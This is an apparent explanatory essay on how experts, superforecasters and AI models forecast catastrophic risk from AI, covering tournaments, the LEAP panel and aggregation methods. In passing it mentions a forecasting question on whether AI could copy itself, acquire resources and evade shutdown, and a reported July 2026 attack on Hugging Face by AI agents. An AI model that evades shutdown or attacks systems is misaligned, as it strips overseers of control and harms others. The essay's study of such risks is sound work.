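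Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The two groups' final estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI differed by a factor of eight. If everyone had given the groups equal weight by taking the geometric average of their odds, both would have ended at about 1.1 percent.

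Forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI training run changed more. Experts began with much higher forecasts than superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs a little. The superforecasters' final median for 2024 was $35 million. Companies were spending well above that by then, so the experts seem to have moved in the wrong direction. Karger cautions that too few people made early forecasts on the shorter-run questions for a proper comparison of this kind.

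Groupthink across the whole tournament doesn't explain the stalemate over AI extinction, because pressure to agree with everyone would have brought the two sides closer together. Participants may still have felt pressure to agree with their own camp. One wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". The order of the stages may have contributed, since participants spent time with people like themselves before meeting the other side, and Sunstein would expect such groups to become more extreme. The organizers could test this by sending some participants straight from private forecasts to mixed teams.

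Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants mostly looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon show whether they were right. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts can also be explained without bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far surpasses people has no reason to predict anything strange within two years.

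Each group also had reason to trust its own judgment, since the experts knew the subject and the superforecasters had a record of accuracy on other subjects. People who disagree about whether expertise or a forecasting record matters more can share all their evidence and still disagree about the answer.

### Dropouts, slow replies and public positions

Other explanations involve the conditions of the debate. At the end, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts remained, so mixed teams would have averaged almost two superforecasters per expert, and only some of the experts worked on AI. Participants who stayed may also have differed from those who left. One commenter suggested that an expert willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas.

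The experts weren't a representative sample. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Many of the experts may therefore have learned about AI risk from the same few writers.

Participants complained about one another's effort. Some described teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent. Others found the work exhausting. In comments on the institute's announcement, a participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and waiting more than a week for replies. By then they had forgotten the details. They also said they never got to know their dozen or so teammates. Another participant wanted video calls because they couldn't recall ever changing their mind in a written comment thread.

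The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never seen the arguments about extinction from AI before and couldn't absorb them while also working on many other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, said that having spent so long among people who took AI seriously had left him "unprepared to explain" why it was underhyped. The institute's later study of the disagreement includes both remarks.

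People may also have found it awkward to back down. According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal version of the paper concedes that participants may not have been anonymous after the first stage, and that people change their minds more easily in private. It proposes keeping judgments anonymous throughout the next tournament, as in the Delphi method. This would help people who had privately changed their minds, but not those who remained unconvinced.

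The tournament's forecasts may depend on the format in which participants answered. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5 percent when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The organizers didn't try both formats on the tournament's participants. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on them, because experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters were used to probabilities.

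Outside reviewers also asked whether displaying earlier forecasts had influenced the answers. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent. If participants read it before the first stage, even their private forecasts weren't fully independent.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute compared the forecasts with what had happened in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI then achieved:

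| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably explains most of each result. Counted as a single surprise, the four results favor the experts by between two and four to one.

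The experts did not have this advantage on green technology. Both groups expected it to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

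The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But it did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumed no change. This would make sense if many of the errors were shared, for instance because most participants thought AI would slow down. The simple rules also had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

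The check doesn't show whether discussion helped, because it doesn't compare the forecasts from before the debates with those from after. It also gives little reason to prefer either the 3 percent or the 0.38 percent estimate, because participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

A larger group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

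### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

Critics of the tournament had said that better participants with more time would have come closer to agreement. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the procedure and results.

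The organizers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given good reasons for putting the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. They also recruited a "concerned" group of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom they expected to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of the concerned group.

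Participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a one-on-one call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", which were questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100.

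The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of the most promising ones, and about an hour each on four. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and could question AI risk experts in three sessions.

After eight weeks the estimates had changed as follows:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
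|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned participants' median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The debate accounted for little of this narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, which they would presumably have noticed without talking to skeptics. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so the group's median rose while its mean fell.

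The researchers found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other. Participants could summarize the opposing arguments well, and they worked much longer than people in most experiments on discussion, though the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organizers had picked people who strongly disagreed, so ordinary experts might have converged more.

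Adversarial collaborations in other fields also rarely lead scholars to abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated. Many came to understand better when each theory applied.

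### What they disagreed about

The researchers had hoped that differing expectations about the next few years would explain much of the disagreement, so that events by 2030 would settle a good part of it. They found that even the best cruxes would settle very little of it.

To see how informative the better questions were, suppose a concerned participant thinks AI has a 25 percent chance of causing catastrophe and some reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 percent. Her expected future estimate is still 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). At least half the participants in each group found a question roughly this informative or better, but the question usually differed between the groups. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how research on aligning AI would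 go, while the skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power.

One crux for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. According to Karger, the skeptics gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance, but it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the kind of demonstration the skeptics asked for than any theoretical argument, although it doesn't by itself meet the question's terms.

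The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work, with medians of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned. They also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 percent, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median answers of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

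The groups agreed about the risk over a thousand years partly because that question also used a broader definition of harm, which included very low human well-being and a halving of the population as well as extinction. When the researchers broadened only the definition, the groups still disagreed. The concerned group gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave 1 percent.

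The two groups behind these figures had different habits of reasoning. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither starting point was a fact that one side could share with the other, in the way the geologist could share her photographs.

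### What an average would have missed

The average of the two groups' final means is about 12 percent, which is six times the highest skeptic's estimate and half the concerned group's mean. A government could have learned almost nothing from this average about why the groups differed. The debates produced a list of disputed points that an official could commission research on, including how quickly AI will become far more capable than people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

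The discussion also revealed some agreement that was not visible in the probability estimates. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that governments should respond the same way whether the chance that 60 percent of humanity will die is 1 percent or 25 percent. The disagreement may matter less than the gap between the estimates implies for an official deciding whether to act at all, but it matters more for deciding how much to spend and how soon.

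Private interviews could have produced some of this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and obtained 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. If the aim is only to find such questions, a group debate may be unnecessary. The institute's later LEAP panel collects forecasts about AI without trying to bring the forecasters together. Interviews are less useful for checking whether opponents understand each other, since people can't correct a caricature of their view unless they hear it.

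In both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes was whether participants' own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, because a change of mind among trusted peers suggests that new evidence has appeared. But peers who are all waiting for one another may be slow to respond to that evidence. If they also recorded their independent impressions, a later reader could tell how many had been persuaded by the evidence and how many by their peers.

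## AI risk forecasts made without discussion

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had published the results of the 2022 tournament, began collecting forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Members individually answer a survey about AI roughly once a month and don't debate their forecasts.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part.

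Each survey has five or six questions, gives background figures and explains what would settle each question. For an event, members give a probability. For a quantity, such as the share of US electricity that AI will use, they usually give three values that they think the true figure has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. They also explain their answers in writing. The institute pays experts up to $2,000 a year and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, far less than participants spent on the 2023 debates.

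### Catastrophe with slow and rapid progress

The ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Members answered for different scenarios of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

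The table gives the median expert's answers for both scenarios, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The last column gives the median without any assumption about progress, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI causes a catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
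| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold.

A fivefold difference between medians doesn't mean the typical expert's estimate rose fivefold. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1, 1 and 4 percent with slow progress, and at 5, 2 and 8 percent with rapid progress. The median rises from 1 to 5 percent, but two of the three experts only doubled their estimates. The institute avoided this problem when it compared AI with other dangers by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30 percent with slow progress.

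In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

Forecasters were much less divided about whether such smaller disasters would happen. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, who had been less worried than the experts in the 2022 tournament, gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent.

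### What a median hides

The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. A few weeks earlier, the panel had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid.

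These forecasts don't contradict each other. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance of much longer lives and a 10 percent chance of disaster will give nearly the same middle estimate as someone who thinks disaster is impossible. A reader who saw only the 95-year estimate wouldn't know that the same people were worried.

A panel's median also hides how much its members disagree. For questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' ranges into one distribution and split its variance into two parts:

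variance of the combined forecast = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance of the experts' means

The first part measures how unsure each expert is, and the second measures how much the experts disagree. Suppose everyone on one panel expects AI to assist with 18 percent of work hours, with a standard deviation of 9 points. On another panel, half the members are certain the figure will be 9 percent, and half are certain it will be 27. Both panels have a mean of 18 percent and a combined standard deviation of 9 points. But the members of the first panel are all equally unsure, while at least half the members of the second are certain of a wrong figure. A government could learn more by asking the second panel why its members disagree.

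LEAP falls between these extremes. Across the first three surveys, individual uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51 percent. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9 percent or less and a quarter said 30 percent or more. They disagreed more about drug discovery. The top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10 percent.

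The split depends partly on how the researchers turned three values into a full range of possibilities, which requires assumptions about the extremes. It also comes from surveys about progress, science and adoption, so it may not hold for forecasts of catastrophe. A median of 10 percent could come from a panel in which nearly everyone said 8 to 12 percent, or from one in which almost half said 0.1 percent and almost half said 50 percent.

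### Three averages of the same five estimates

When experts disagree that much, the rule for combining their estimates can determine the answer. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. Their median is 5 percent and their mean is about 13 percent. Converted to odds, the estimates are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the fifth root of their product, is about 0.036 to 1, or 3.5 percent. A ministry that acts on any risk above 10 percent would act if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other rules.

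The rules also respond differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five estimates | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The mean makes sense if the ministry thinks one of the five understands the risk but the ministry doesn't know which one. The median protects against people who exaggerate or misread the question, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. The geometric mean of odds is consistent with Bayes's theorem when new evidence arrives, but it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, which people state unreliably, as the public's estimates of extinction risk showed.

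Real surveys produce similar gaps. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent.

LEAP usually reports medians, but it uses means when members divide 100 percent among several scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100 percent. If three people answer 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/30/60, the medians are 20, 30 and 20, which add up to 70 percent.

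A ministry that receives a single figure can't tell that one of its five experts thinks catastrophe is as likely as not, whichever rule the clerk uses to combine the estimates. Aggregation preserves dissent only if the organizer also publishes the spread of the estimates and the reasons for them. The ministry can then see that someone disagrees, and may learn from the reasons whether that person knows something the others don't.

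### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first LEAP survey, a problem arose before anyone combined the answers. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported the second figure as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists, not a probability.

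In November 2025, critics objected that the question hadn't asked for a probability. One of them, commenting on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, gave the analogy of a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote but might give that candidate a 70, 80 or 90 percent chance of winning.

People with very different beliefs could give the same answer to the LEAP question. Suppose Hana thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't, so she answers 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 percent. Viktor is certain that progress will be moderate, but he also answers 24 because he expects 24 percent of the panel to call it rapid. A third member might misread the question and answer 24 because that is the probability she gives to rapid progress.

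The institute asked about votes because researchers can count them and use them to reward accurate forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. But it accepted the criticism and corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction couldn't repair the data, because nobody knows how many members had answered the question they expected instead of the one they were asked. Averaging more answers doesn't help if many people make the same mistake, and if they make different ones, the average mixes answers to different questions. The eighth survey asked more clearly about a future vote. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, members gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree that artificial general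 intelligence exists.

Even a question that everyone understands can be narrower than it looks. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

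Grace and colleagues found that wording can matter even more. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is arguably a set of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

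People who discuss a question can notice that they understand it differently, as they did in the Great Barrier Reef study. If a panel never meets, its organizers have to test the questions beforehand and look for misunderstandings in the written explanations. Murphy and colleagues dropped one question, about the use of AI in schools, because so many people had misinterpreted it.

### Who answers a survey

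Experts who are willing to answer may also differ from those who aren't. The institute listed about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them completed at least one of the first three surveys. The rest of the 339 participants came through recommendations from invitees and other sources. About 11 percent of the policy specialists on the lists took part, compared with 8.5 percent of the computer scientists and economists and 3.5 percent of the people in industry.

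People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of the experts the institute set out to survey but 28 percent of those who answered, so they were more than twice as likely as others to take part. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18 percent of the target group but only 8 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones, which hardly changed the results of the first three surveys.

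That is reassuring, but the correction assumes that people who didn't answer think like those in the same group who did. If economists who consider AI risk absurd ignore the invitation, giving more weight to the economists who answered won't recover the missing opinions. About 85 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited also didn't respond, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

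The results also depend on which experts are invited. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33 percent of AI practitioners had a favorable view of the technology's long-term impact, compared with 56 percent of the experts in a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center. The public was also less favorable in the newer survey (10 percent, compared with 17 in Pew's), so the choice of experts doesn't account for the whole difference. Different wording or a change in the public mood could have affected both groups.

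### Separate answers from the same reading

LEAP's members could make the same mistakes even if they answer separately, because they follow the same news, read many of the same reports and all see the same background figures.

In the question about AI and work, the institute told everyone that AI was assisting with 2 percent of work hours, an estimate from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. Someone who expected ninefold growth from 2 percent would have forecast 18 percent, the panel's median. The same growth from 4.1 percent would give 37 percent. Not everyone will have reasoned this way, but the outdated figure could have shifted hundreds of forecasts in the same direction.

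*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, framing and selection among the main limits of expert surveys. It suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help researchers tell real changes of mind from noise.

The four professions on the panel gave similar forecasts. When the institute compared them in pairs on the first three surveys, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Economists and computer scientists may have reached the same conclusions through different reasoning or read the same things.

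The wide disagreement within each profession shows that members don't all copy a single source, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. Members could disagree widely and still share an error, like the engineers who used the same flood table.

Repeating the survey may also make the answers less independent over time. The institute publishes each survey's results and wants members to compare their forecasts with other people's. The eighth survey was the first to reuse a question from the original survey. By then, members could have looked up the panel's 2025 answers, so the process had begun to resemble a very slow Delphi exercise. The institute could measure this influence by asking members which reports and people they relied on, and by collecting their independent impressions separately.

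### Four AI models and a median

In September 2026 the institute launched a panel whose members are AI models, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It works as follows, according to the launch announcement and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026):

1. The institute takes the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family.
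2. Each model does its own research, choosing what to search for on the web and which sources to read.
3. Each model submits probabilities, a short explanation and its key sources.
4. The institute publishes each model's forecasts and their unweighted median.

The institute repeats this every week, which would exhaust a human panel. It also asks the models how their forecasts would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed fast improvement over the next six months, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

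The models' first forecasts were higher than the LEAP experts' answers to similar questions a few months earlier:

| | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6 percent. The middle two estimates therefore averaged 6 percent. Since neither could be above 7.5 percent, neither could be below 4.5 percent, so three of the four models gave estimates between 4.5 and 7.5 percent.

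The models' agreement would be stronger evidence if they were less alike. Two of the first four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They can all search the same web, where they may find the results of LEAP and the 2022 tournament, though they evidently didn't just copy LEAP's median.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. That is a bad sign for a panel of the most capable models, although the pattern may not carry over from test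 questions to forecasts about 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the models mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. Critics question how much of that success is the models' own. For some questions, the test shows forecasters the current prediction market price. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by humans.

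Copying a market price makes sense when the price is accurate, as it often is. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some important areas. But those questions took at most a few years to resolve. No market has a tested record on catastrophes in 2050, so a model has no reliable number to copy for them, only other people's opinions.

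### Ten bots or 274

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs (bots) compete with ten experienced human forecasters (Pros). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares the Pros with teams of bots on a scale where zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots did worse. The team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the −11.3 that the best bots scored two years earlier on different questions.

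The larger team must have failed because its other 264 members were less accurate than the best ten, or wrong in the same direction more often. Correlated errors alone would have limited the benefit of adding equally good members, but wouldn't have made the average worse. In a plain average of all 274, the best ten have less than 4 percent of the weight, and the geologist would have similarly little on a very large dam panel.

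But combining a few good bots seems to have worked well. Four of the ten Pros individually ranked above every bot, yet the team of ten bots did about as well as the team of Pros. This suggests that the best bots made somewhat different errors, which partly canceled out.

To repeat this success, an organizer has to choose the ten forecasters before the answers are known, using their records on similar questions. Metaculus can build such records because its questions resolve within months. For AI catastrophe, the closest substitute is accuracy on short-run questions, which was little help in choosing between the worried and the skeptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament.
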